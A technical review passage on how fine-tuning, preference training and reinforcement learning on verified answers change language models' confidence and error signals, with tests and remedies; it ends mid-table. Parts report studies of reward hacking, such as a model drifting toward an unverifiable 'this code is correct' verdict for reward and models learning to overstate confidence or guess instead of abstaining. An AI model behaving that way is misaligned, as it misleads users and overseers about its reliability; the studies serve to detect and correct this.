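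They conclude that fine-tuning distorts a model's uncertainty but doesn't erase it. Their results show that some of the signal remains, but they tested no pretrained models, so we can't tell how much fine-tuning removed. An AUROC of 0.855 after fine-tuning could reflect no loss from a base model at 0.85 or a large loss from one at 0.95. The correlation with accuracy is also across different models, so it doesn't show that a single model's AUROC rises as preference training continues.

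*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, using six model families with 4 to 12 billion weights. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, whether statements about geography and other facts were true, and whether hotel reviews were genuine, but not whether their own answers were right. Laubrock also compared the models' answers with probes on their activations. The AUROCs below measure how well the answers separated human from AI texts, or true from false statements. They are converted from Laubrock's d′ using the formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

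Probes separated the texts well by authorship, with a median AUROC of 0.83 on short chat messages and over 0.95 on newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The models used this information poorly in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. On the textbook summaries, the AUROC of Gemma 3 12B's answers fell from 0.88 to 0.68.

Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave the opposite result. Probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every base model, but some of these models answered badly. Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, had an AUROC of 0.27, so it tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised this almost to 1. Laubrock also found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false in the fine-tuning data of two of the model families,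 but none to judge authorship. This could explain why the models got better at judging truth and worse at judging authorship.

In the models with checkpoints from each stage, most of the changes in authorship judgments also came during supervised fine-tuning. Apertus's AUROC on the textbook summaries fell from 0.62 to 0.49 at that stage and then stayed level through reinforcement learning and DPO. In one version of OLMo 3, however, judgments of chat messages became clearly worse only during DPO. The overall pattern fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning did more damage than RLHF, although the two studies measured different things.

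Laubrock found more extreme log-odds after post-training too. Some prompts said that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others said 80%. Changing the figure from 20% to 80% should shift the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. The size of the shift depended on how the prompt stated the percentages, but the results suggest that post-trained models can overreact to information as well as overstate their confidence.

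These results show that a model can hold information its answers don't use, and that post-training can increase or reduce that use. They don't show this for information about the model's own errors. Whether a model's answer is correct depends on what that particular model knows, unlike the truth of "Bokaro is not in China," which is the same for every model. The authorship probes could also have relied on ordinary features of the text. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so the task didn't require special self-knowledge.

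Some of the information was also lost. In four of the six families, probes at the position where the model forms its answer became less accurate on at least one set of texts. The difference between losing information and failing to express it is therefore probably a matter of degree.

An experiment by Laubrock suggests that training a model to express a judgment about one kind of text can make its judgments worse on another. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether German news articles came from an AI. The added examples raised AUROC from about 0.48 to 0.94 on the newspaper segments but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.34 on chat messages, because the features that marked AI news articles didn't mark AI chat messages in the same way. If error signals behave similarly, a model that learns to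 state its confidence on trivia could become more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones on another task. Laubrock's tasks can't establish whether this happens, so developers should test for it directly.

### Tests to run on a new model

A developer can begin by giving multiple-choice questions to the three checkpoints from before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after preference training. Laubrock excluded cases in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the permitted answers, because their relative probabilities are then weak evidence of what the model would write. The order of the options can also affect the answer. On the chat messages, the OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" for 89% of texts with the options in one order and for none in the other order. Averaging over both orders reduces this problem.

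If ECE rises after preference training, the developer can fit a single temperature on some of the questions, then test it on the rest and on a different task. If it restores calibration on both, that would repeat Kadavath and colleagues' result and suggest that training mainly changed the scale of the model's confidence. If each task needs its own temperature, the reward probably affected the tasks differently, and confidence may no longer be comparable between them. A fall in AUROC on questions whose correctness didn't change would be more serious.

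Stated confidence needs a separate test. The developer can also run Leng and colleagues' test on the reward model before training begins, since it only requires adding confidence scores to existing replies. If the reward model gives a wrong answer a higher score when it includes "Confidence: 9", and the training prompts ask for confidence, the language model will learn to write it.

If answer probability and stated confidence both become worse indicators of error, a probe refitted to predict whether the model's own answers are correct can show whether the model still holds that information. OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so outside researchers can run this test without training a language model.

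## Checking a model after reinforcement learning on verified answers

In preference training, a language model can become confident in false answers because people liked how they sounded. In RLVR, a program checks each final answer, so the reward nearly always goes to correct answers. However, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and the reward doesn't depend on how unsure the model was, so the model's confidence may be no better founded than after preference training.

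### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

Take a group of questions that look alike to a model, each with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose A is right on 60% of them and the model can't tell which. If it answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

This is a straight line in p, so the best choice is to answer A every time. Under the log loss of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best choice is 60%:

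| Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.520 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.580 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 0.598 | 1.848 |
| 100% | 0.600 | infinite |

The same holds if A is right only 51% of the time, since the line still slopes upwards. A model that reached the optimum would therefore be fully confident in every answer, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

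Training approaches this limit without reaching it, and the ranking can stay correct along the way. If q_A and q_B are the chances that each answer is right, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of A is p(1 − p)(q_A − q_B), so at a given p, stronger evidence for A gives a larger push toward it. Suppose p starts at 50% on two kinds of question, one where A is right 60% of the time and one where it is right 90% of the time, and training adjusts the two separately. When p reaches 98% on the 60% questions, it is at about 99.5% on the 90% questions. Both figures are too high but in the right order. A real network shares its weights across questions, so this order isn't guaranteed, but the linear reward alone gives a clearer reason to expect poor calibration than poor separability.

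A penalty for moving away from the original model would limit how confident the model becomes, as it does in preference training, but in RLVR this penalty is often tiny or absent. With a coefficient of 0.001, which two of the studies below use, an expected reward difference of 0.2 would add 200 to the log-odds before the penalty offset the reward.

A right-or-wrong reward also discourages a model from saying "I don't know." That response scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right does better on average. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this incentive to guess a key limitation of RLVR. For example, a model might abstain on 20 of 100 questions and get 60 of the other 80 right. If RLVR leads it to guess on those 20 and it gets five right, accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but the number of wrong answers rises from 20 to 35. *The Hidden Costs and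 Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers reporting RLVR's gains often mistake this kind of change for better reasoning.

### Following one model through GRPO

The most common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt i with reward r_i gets an advantage of

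$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't affect the update.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence during this kind of training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model already finished as a chat assistant, on maths problems for about 120 steps, with eight attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, mean confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Their measure of overconfidence on the 2025 AIME also rose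 during training.

They compared the model before and after the run on five sets of competition-style problems:

| Average over five tests | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE of token-based confidence | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| AUROC of token-based confidence | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Two of these averages differ from the published ones. Ma and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.796 before GRPO and an ECE of 0.248 after it, but their results for the five tests average 0.776 and 0.263. The fall in AUROC is therefore probably about 0.03, not 0.05. AUROC also rose on one of the five tests, and each AIME has only 30 problems. Accuracy rose by 11 points at the same time, so the selection effect could explain the fall in AUROC. Stated confidence lost more of its ability to signal errors and was barely better than chance after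 GRPO.

On three programming tests, AUROC rose after GRPO, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. So the run made the model more confident, but it didn't consistently make that confidence a less reliable guide to errors.

The calibration figures need some care. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. But the product for 500 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each would be below 0.01, so a mean confidence of 0.88 suggests that they averaged over tokens in some way. As in Ruan and colleagues' maths experiments, there is little reason to expect such an average to match the chance that the final answer is right. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula it can't exceed ECE, but it does, so they must have computed it differently.

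### The argument from conflicting gradients

One of the two explanations Ma and colleagues offer for the rise in confidence is the linear reward. They claim to prove that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. Such an optimum exists, but when several responses are right, any mixture of them also earns full reward. The proof therefore explains why a model would become certain of its answer, but not why it would become certain of how to reach it.

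Their other explanation is that accuracy and calibration pull the weights in opposite directions. A step that raises accuracy makes right responses more likely. If right responses also tend to be the confident ones, the step raises average confidence too, which is the wrong direction for a model that is already overconfident. In symbols,

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\varphi) < 0$$

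where R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, φ is the confidence of a response, c is the average confidence and ℓ is the calibration loss. The inner product takes account of how changes in the weights change the model's output.

This derivation treats accuracy as fixed in the calibration loss, although the same step raises it. If accuracy can change, the step raises average confidence in proportion to Cov(R, φ) and accuracy in proportion to Var(R). For a question the model gets right 40% of the time, Var(R) is 0.24. With a confidence variance of 0.006, the covariance can't exceed about 0.04. Accuracy then rises at least six times as fast as confidence, and the gap between them narrows. That fits the fall in ECE but doesn't explain the rise in confidence. The derivation also assumes that each response keeps the same confidence throughout training, but training raises the token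 probabilities of the responses it rewards.

Their fix has the model write a confidence score after its answer. It trains the score's tokens separately, towards a target that combines whether that answer was right with how often the group of sampled answers was right. Accuracy stayed level with GRPO's, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.128.

### What happens as the run gets longer

A run of 120 steps is short compared with the 1,400 that Ettinger and colleagues report for the smaller Olmo 3 model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a much longer run, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B went through the same set of maths problems 20 times. Its success rate on the training problems kept rising after its accuracy on held-out problems had largely levelled off. The later updates mainly narrowed the range of correct solutions the model wrote.

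The paper attributes the narrowing to how RLVR samples. If a model uses one correct method 30% of the time and another 10%, the first gets three times as much reinforcement and its lead grows. The linear argument, which doesn't distinguish between correct methods, lacks this mechanism. The narrowing also resembles the over-memorization that Ruan and colleagues found in fine-tuning, where a model kept its accuracy but lost its variety. But a loss of variety among correct solutions doesn't show that the model has become more confident in its wrong answers. Testing that would require measuring agreement and AUROC on the held-out problems over the same 20 epochs.

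A longer run can also undo damage from earlier in training. *Honesty Is a Race* studies training that gives a fixed reward b for a verdict no program can check, such as "this code is correct", and a larger reward r for the opposite verdict if the model backs it with a valid proof. If a fraction p of its proofs are valid, proving yields a higher average reward when pr exceeds b. In four runs of 160 steps on logic puzzles, with pr starting slightly below b, the model at first drifted towards the unchecked verdict. All four runs then recovered because the model got better at writing proofs, which raised p, and by the end it gave the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the cases where that verdict was right. In four control runs, proofs were rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate, and the model ended up giving the unchecked verdict almost every time. A developer who tested only a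 checkpoint from the low point of the first four runs would have missed the recovery and concluded that the reward had failed.

The error probes in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* gave the steadiest results across successive checkpoints, and this held for each of three kinds of planted arithmetic error. The range of problems that the model, OLMo 2 1B, could solve didn't shrink either. Given 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, it solved about 121 at least once early in training and 124 late. The paper suggests that probes trained before RLVR should keep working afterwards, but the experiment didn't test this because it fitted new probes at each checkpoint. Planted errors may also be easier to detect than the model's own.

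### Why the last token says so little after reasoning

For a model that reasons before it answers, "the probability of the answer" can mean two things. One is the chance of reaching that answer over all the reasoning the model might write, which a user can estimate by sampling many responses. The other is the probability of the final answer token given a particular piece of reasoning. The linear argument is about the first, but software usually reports the second.

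Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested what the final token's probability measures. They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, before doing any RLVR themselves. In at least 94% of the responses, the model gave its answer a probability above 0.99. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option, the model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely that option is to be right.

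On a test of common sense, reinforcement learning on verified answers with GRPO raised the smallest model's accuracy from 67.5% to 73.7% and cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.299 to 0.244. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 97.4% before training and 98.1% after. On that assumption, the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy, since confidence barely changed.

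Yaldiz and colleagues found much better calibration after supervised fine-tuning, with an ECE of 0.074 on the same test. But the fine-tuned model gave its answer immediately, while the GRPO model reasoned first. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly and poorly calibrated when they reasoned, so the reasoning, rather than the training method, could explain some of the difference.

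### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems. The supervised version learned from correct solutions by a stronger model. The RL version used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The distilled version wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities at every token.

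They measured confidence by how sharply the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few options. Before any reasoning, this gives a score for the first token of the reply. They tested whether that score was higher on problems the model would go on to solve, taking the most common answer among its samples:

| Version | Average AUROC before reasoning | AUROC on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 0.613 |
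| Supervised | 0.526 | 0.580 |
| RL | 0.320 | 0.255 |
| Distilled | 0.644 | 0.734 |

An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, which means the RL model was usually more confident on the problems it failed than on those it solved. The score still carries information, since reversing it would give 0.680, better than any other version in the table. The RL model was below 0.5 on all four tests, so this pattern is unlikely to be an accident, though the other three tests have only 30 or 40 problems each. Li and colleagues don't suggest reversing the score, and it would be risky without labelled problems from the same source, because nothing in the training explains why the direction should be stable. The first word of a solution is often a stock opening, so the score may depend more on phrasing than on any estimate of difficulty.

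As the RL model worked through a problem, right and wrong solutions started with nearly the same confidence and then separated once it had committed to an approach. To test confidence in finished solutions, Li and colleagues averaged it over the full text, kept the most confident 10% of the samples for each problem and took a majority vote among them:

| Version | Vote among all samples | Vote among the most confident 10% |
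|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distilled | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Only the RL model gained substantially. Its largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, where its score rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, a difference of between three and four problems. But it also improved on the 500 problems of MATH500, from 83.2% to 86.7%. Filtering hurt the distilled model because its confidence became higher in wrong solutions than in right ones towards the end.

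RL therefore made confidence misleading at the start of a reply and informative by the end, rather than simply removing the error signal. But the score before reasoning has to rank different problems, while the filter only has to rank several attempts at the same problem. Choosing which problems to send to a human reviewer requires a ranking across problems, which Li and colleagues don't report for finished solutions.

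Other evidence suggests that ranking across problems is possible. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, trained a simple classifier on how uncertainty rises and falls over a solution. On school maths, it predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.786 for a small DeepSeek R1 model and 0.727 for a small Qwen3 model, both trained to reason at length. Uncertainty fell more steeply in right solutions than in wrong ones. AUROCs across all five models reached 0.807, so training for reasoning hadn't removed the signal, but comparing different models can't show whether training had weakened it.

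### Supervised training, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways, for 1,600 steps each, on data from seven tasks. On four tasks the model chose from a list of labels, and they took its probability for the chosen label as its confidence. On the others it wrote a free answer, and they then asked "Is this answer correct?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The averages were:

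| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, which is true compared with supervised training. Compared with the starting model, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and slightly improved ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They report that the starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the GRPO result is mild evidence that more reinforcement learning need not lower AUROC further.

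The training data included examples of the model judging its own answers, which makes the experiment an unusually direct test of the linear argument. In the GRPO run, a correct verdict on an answer earned one point. If an answer has a chance q of being right, "Yes" earns q on average and "No" earns 1 − q, so the best policy is to say "Yes" whenever q is above one half and "No" whenever it is below. Supervised training used the log loss, which is lowest when the probability of "Yes" equals q. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The middle groups, with the share of right answers followed by the average confidence, were:

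| Group | Starting model | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 34%, 0.977 | 30%, 0.000 | 23%, 0.312 |
| Fifth | 45%, 1.000 | 44%, 0.011 | 44%, 0.457 |
| Sixth | 59%, 1.000 | 67%, 0.959 | 64%, 0.644 |
| Seventh | 74%, 1.000 | 79%, 1.000 | 81%, 0.784 |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from about 0 to about 1 as the share of correct answers passes one half, as the argument predicts. After supervised training, confidence rises with that share.

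The table also shows that an extremely overconfident model's confidence can still rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. The starting model's confidence rounds to 1.000 in every group from the fifth upwards, yet the share of right answers in those groups climbs from 45% to 94%. The differences in confidence that preserve the ranking are in the later decimal places. GRPO raised AUROC on all three tasks where the model judged its own answers, for instance from 0.829 to 0.869 on trivia. It lowered AUROC on some of the other tasks, including news classification, where it fell from 0.750 to 0.700.

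Such extreme scores are still awkward to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. With the supervised model, the same change increased the share from under 2% to over 83%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searches.

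Ordinary RLVR rewards a model's answers but not its judgments of them, so the results for self-judgment may not apply to it. Xie and colleagues report results only from the end of each run, so they can't show whether AUROC changed during training.

### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, which should remove the incentive to claim certainty. They studied questions whose answers depend partly on chance. The model states the probability that something will happen, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

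Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the model forecasts 70% in one attempt and 90% in the other. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores higher by 0.25. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores lower by 1.10. On average it scores lower by about 0.15 (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10 ≈ −0.15), so training should favour the accurate forecast. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into +1 for the higher score and −1 for the lower. The 90% forecast now gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, for an average advantage of +0.4. The normalisation has removed the heavy penalty that makes the logarithmic score proper. Larger groups reduce the effect, but the bias grows as the model becomes more confident, so it reinforces itself.

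In a simulation with 20 categories of event, GRPO drove every forecast to the lowest or highest permitted value, 1% or 99%, and ECE reached 0.239. Without the division it was 0.002. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell:

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
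| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

AUROC here measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. GRPO's loss is small, and accuracy is nearly the same for all three.

During this experiment's 16 epochs of training, GRPO's reward on held-out experiments began to fall early, while the other two algorithms did best at epoch 15. Bereket and Leskovec also evaluated GRPO at epoch 15 to see how it behaved with longer training, so a GRPO model stopped early would probably have scored better. Whether longer training hurt the forecasts therefore depended on a single term in the algorithm.

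Removing the division doesn't solve the problem with a right-or-wrong reward, because the reward is linear either way. The runs in *Honesty Is a Race* left out the division, and many still collapsed into one verdict.

### Testing a run in progress

Since the signal can fall and recover, a developer should test checkpoints throughout the run, not just at the start and end. Each test should also record how often the model abstains, as *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* recommends. If accuracy and wrong answers both rise during a run, the model is probably guessing on questions where it used to abstain.

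For a model that reasons, agreement among complete samples or confidence averaged over the solution is a more promising error signal than the probability of the last token. The developer should save log-probabilities at full precision, because rounding to two or three decimals would turn much of the remaining ranking into ties. The developer should also check the direction of each score on labelled problems. In Li and colleagues' RL model, a score stayed informative but reversed direction, so a system that sent low-confidence problems to a reviewer would mostly send ones it was going to solve.

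## Choosing a remedy

If a checkpoint's AUROC hasn't fallen and only its level of confidence is wrong, a developer can rescale the scores without changing the model. If the ranking has got worse, rescaling can't repair it, and the developer needs a different signal or different training. It makes sense to try the quicker options first, because some of the slower ones mainly improve calibration, which rescaling might fix in minutes.

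### When only the level of confidence is wrong

Temperature scaling fits one number. A slightly more flexible method fits two, a and b, and replaces each confidence c with

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Changing b shifts the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, so this method can lower a confidence of 50%, which dividing the log-odds by a temperature leaves unchanged. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits both numbers on 500 to 1,000 marked answers and requires a to be positive, which preserves the order of the answers. It also moves scores of exactly 0 or 1 inwards by a millionth, because their log-odds would be infinite.

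Rescaling can greatly improve calibration. *CRS-Bench* (2026) reports that standard rescaling methods cut ECE by 54% to 77% in six tests on medical image models, while AUROC changed by only about 0.001.

Improving a score's ranking requires changing something other than its scale. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) trained scores that predict whether a model can answer a question from a given passage. On SQuAD, a reading test, changing the unanswerable examples in the training data raised AUROC from 0.923 to 0.947 for a Qwen model. No increasing rescaling of the weaker score could have closed that gap, because it would have left the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

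### Looking for a better signal in the same model

Stated confidence can fail while another signal still works. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They then compared several ways of getting a confidence score from that model, both on HotpotQA and on six other tests:

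| Confidence signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe on the final layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate predictor | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA, so its stated confidence's ECE of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what we'd expect if it claimed certainty in every answer. Of the four signals, answer probability was the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones on HotpotQA. By ECE alone, it looks almost as bad as stated confidence, but rescaling could fix its ECE. Rescaling answer probability isn't always enough, though. After a similar run on maths problems, answer probability had an AUROC of only 0.52, even when tested on maths.

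The probabilities a model assigns to different confidence scores can also contain more information than the single score in its reply. If a model has a 60% chance of writing "90" and a 40% chance of writing "50", the reply shows only one of them, picked at random, while the weighted average, 74, uses both. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sampled number with an average over the digits the model might have written. On maths, this raised the AUROC of Qwen3-8B from 0.644 to 0.765 before any further training, and from 0.775 to 0.864 after ordinary GRPO. The method requires no training, only access to the token probabilities, but it barely changed the GRPO model's ECE (0.199 to 0.192), so a developer would still need to rescale the averages.

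### Training a separate correctness predictor

If none of the existing signals ranks answers well enough, a developer can train a predictor on answers marked right or wrong. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that a thousand marked answers were enough to beat prompting and sampling methods. Their main experiments used about 20,000 examples from 16 datasets and six models with 7 or 13 billion weights.

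One study compared a small network that took a frozen model's activations as input with a predictor that could also adjust the model through LoRA adapters. The frozen activations were good enough on multiple-choice questions, but open-ended questions required the adapters. Adding a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from their original values cut average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% and raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.716. Each training run took roughly one to three GPU-days.

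Kapoor and colleagues also found that a model could learn to predict another model's errors. A developer could therefore keep the predictor in a separate model, so that further training of the main model wouldn't change it. The developer would still need to check the predictor at each new checkpoint, because the main model's errors would change.

Predictors can fail badly on unfamiliar questions. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested predictors for two Qwen models trained on maths. The predictors had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.83 on maths tests, but only 0.51 and 0.57 on other reasoning and factual tests. Kapoor and colleagues report much better transfer to new kinds of question, probably because they used broad training data. Kadavath and colleagues likewise found that a detector trained on trivia gave better probabilities on arithmetic after they added other tasks to its training set.

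### Changing the fine-tuning loss

Developers who can repeat a fine-tuning run may be able to prevent some of the damage. Most methods do this by keeping the loss from rewarding ever-higher confidence in the training answers.

Label smoothing lowers the training target for the right option from 100% to 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε over the other options. If ε is 0.05, the loss increases when the model assigns more than 95% to the right answer on a training question. This limit is the same for every question, however hard it is.

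Focal loss multiplies the usual log loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer y:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\ln p_y$$

With γ = 2, an answer to which the model already gives 90% probability contributes only a hundredth of its usual loss, so training does less to raise that probability. The loss is not a proper scoring rule. On a question with two options, if one is right 90% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives that option a probability of only about 70%. The loss therefore encourages underconfidence, which can offset the overconfidence that comes from memorising.

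Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples. If a blend is 70% one example and 30% another, its label is 70% the first answer and 30% the second, so the model learns to be less certain about inputs that fall between examples. Words can't be averaged, so mixup in a language model has to blend the model's numerical representations of the text. Flat-minima training is the method that improved both AUROC and ECE in the image classifiers above.

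### Tying a model to its own early checkpoint

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* presents EUA-Cal, a method that ties the model's confidence to that of an earlier copy of itself. The paper motivates the method with training curves for two image classifiers and for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. In all three runs, ECE on held-out examples was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

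In one training run on images, the researchers grouped the examples by how confident the model was at epoch 60 of 200. With ordinary training, its confidence on the uncertain examples later rose almost to the level of the certain ones. This suggests that the model lost information about which examples were difficult, as well as becoming more confident overall, although the researchers didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The learning rate also fell to a fifth of its previous value at epoch 60, so the best epoch might have been different with another schedule.

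The method saves the early model and then trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[-\ln p_{i,y_i} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\bigl(p_i^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p_i\bigr) + \beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(q_i\,\|\,p_i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where p_i is the current model's distribution over the options for example i and y_i is the right option. The term with α penalises the model for departing from the early model's predictions. The term with β does the same for a second distribution, q_i, which comes from the early model's activations. To compute q_i, the method averages the activations of all training examples with the same label, giving more weight to those the early model was surer of. It then measures how close example i is to each of these averages. The researchers recommend values between 0.1 and 0.3 for α and β.

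Up to a constant, the three terms together are a log loss with a softened target. The best probability for the right option is

$$\frac{1 + \alpha\,p^{\text{early}}_{y} + \beta\,q_{y}}{1+\alpha+\beta}$$

Suppose α and β are both 0.2. If the early model and q both assign the right option a probability of 95%, the target is about 99%. If they both assign it 30%, the target is 80%. This works like label smoothing with a separate ceiling for each question, which could in principle help preserve the ranking.

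The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge with each method. In a separate experiment they trained it on ARC-Easy, an easier set from the same source, and tested it on common-sense questions:

| Method | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | ECE, common sense after training on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.24% | 81.31% | 25.42% |
| Label smoothing | 15.23% | 79.81% | 21.82% |
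| Flat minima | 13.17% | 82.19% | 25.33% |
| Focal loss | 12.97% | 80.94% | 19.49% |
| Mixup | 10.53% | 79.61% | 23.78% |
| Early anchor | 3.60% | 80.94% | 12.48% |

The result for label smoothing is about what a fixed ceiling on confidence would produce. The researchers set the smoothing to 0.05. A model that assigned 95% confidence to every answer and got 79.81% right would have an ECE of 15.19%, almost exactly the reported figure.

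The early anchor had by far the lowest ECE of these methods, and it answered only about four fewer questions correctly out of 1,172 than ordinary fine-tuning did. The loss of accuracy was larger in the ARC-Easy experiment, where the anchored model scored 77.6% on ARC-Challenge and the ordinary one scored 79.8%. Using a later, more accurate checkpoint as the anchor gave worse calibration, with an ECE on ARC-Challenge of 9.71% instead of 3.60%. The best anchor there was the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, so much of the benefit may come from keeping the calibration the model already had.

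However, the comparison leaves out temperature scaling, so we can't tell how much of the improvement a developer could have got without retraining. The paper also doesn't test whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It reports AUROC only for distinguishing images in the training categories from images in other datasets. One rival method, a loss designed to improve the ordering of confidence scores, had the highest ECE of any method on ARC-Challenge, at 18.17%. It may still have ranked answers better than the methods with lower ECE.

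### Repairing a model after preference training

A developer who downloads a finished chat model can't change its original training but can train it a little further, as Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) did in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that preference training teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies, and that the model then does the same with the options in a multiple-choice question.

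Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model for five epochs on 3,000 multiple-choice questions to give the letter of the right answer. They also tried adding an explicit penalty for calibration error, but it made little difference, so the main version is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the log loss. A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raises accuracy much further but makes calibration worse, so this version keeps the penalty, which groups questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and pulls confidence towards that accuracy.

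| Model | Before: ECE, accuracy | Temperature scaling: ECE | Main version: ECE, accuracy | Second version: ECE, accuracy |
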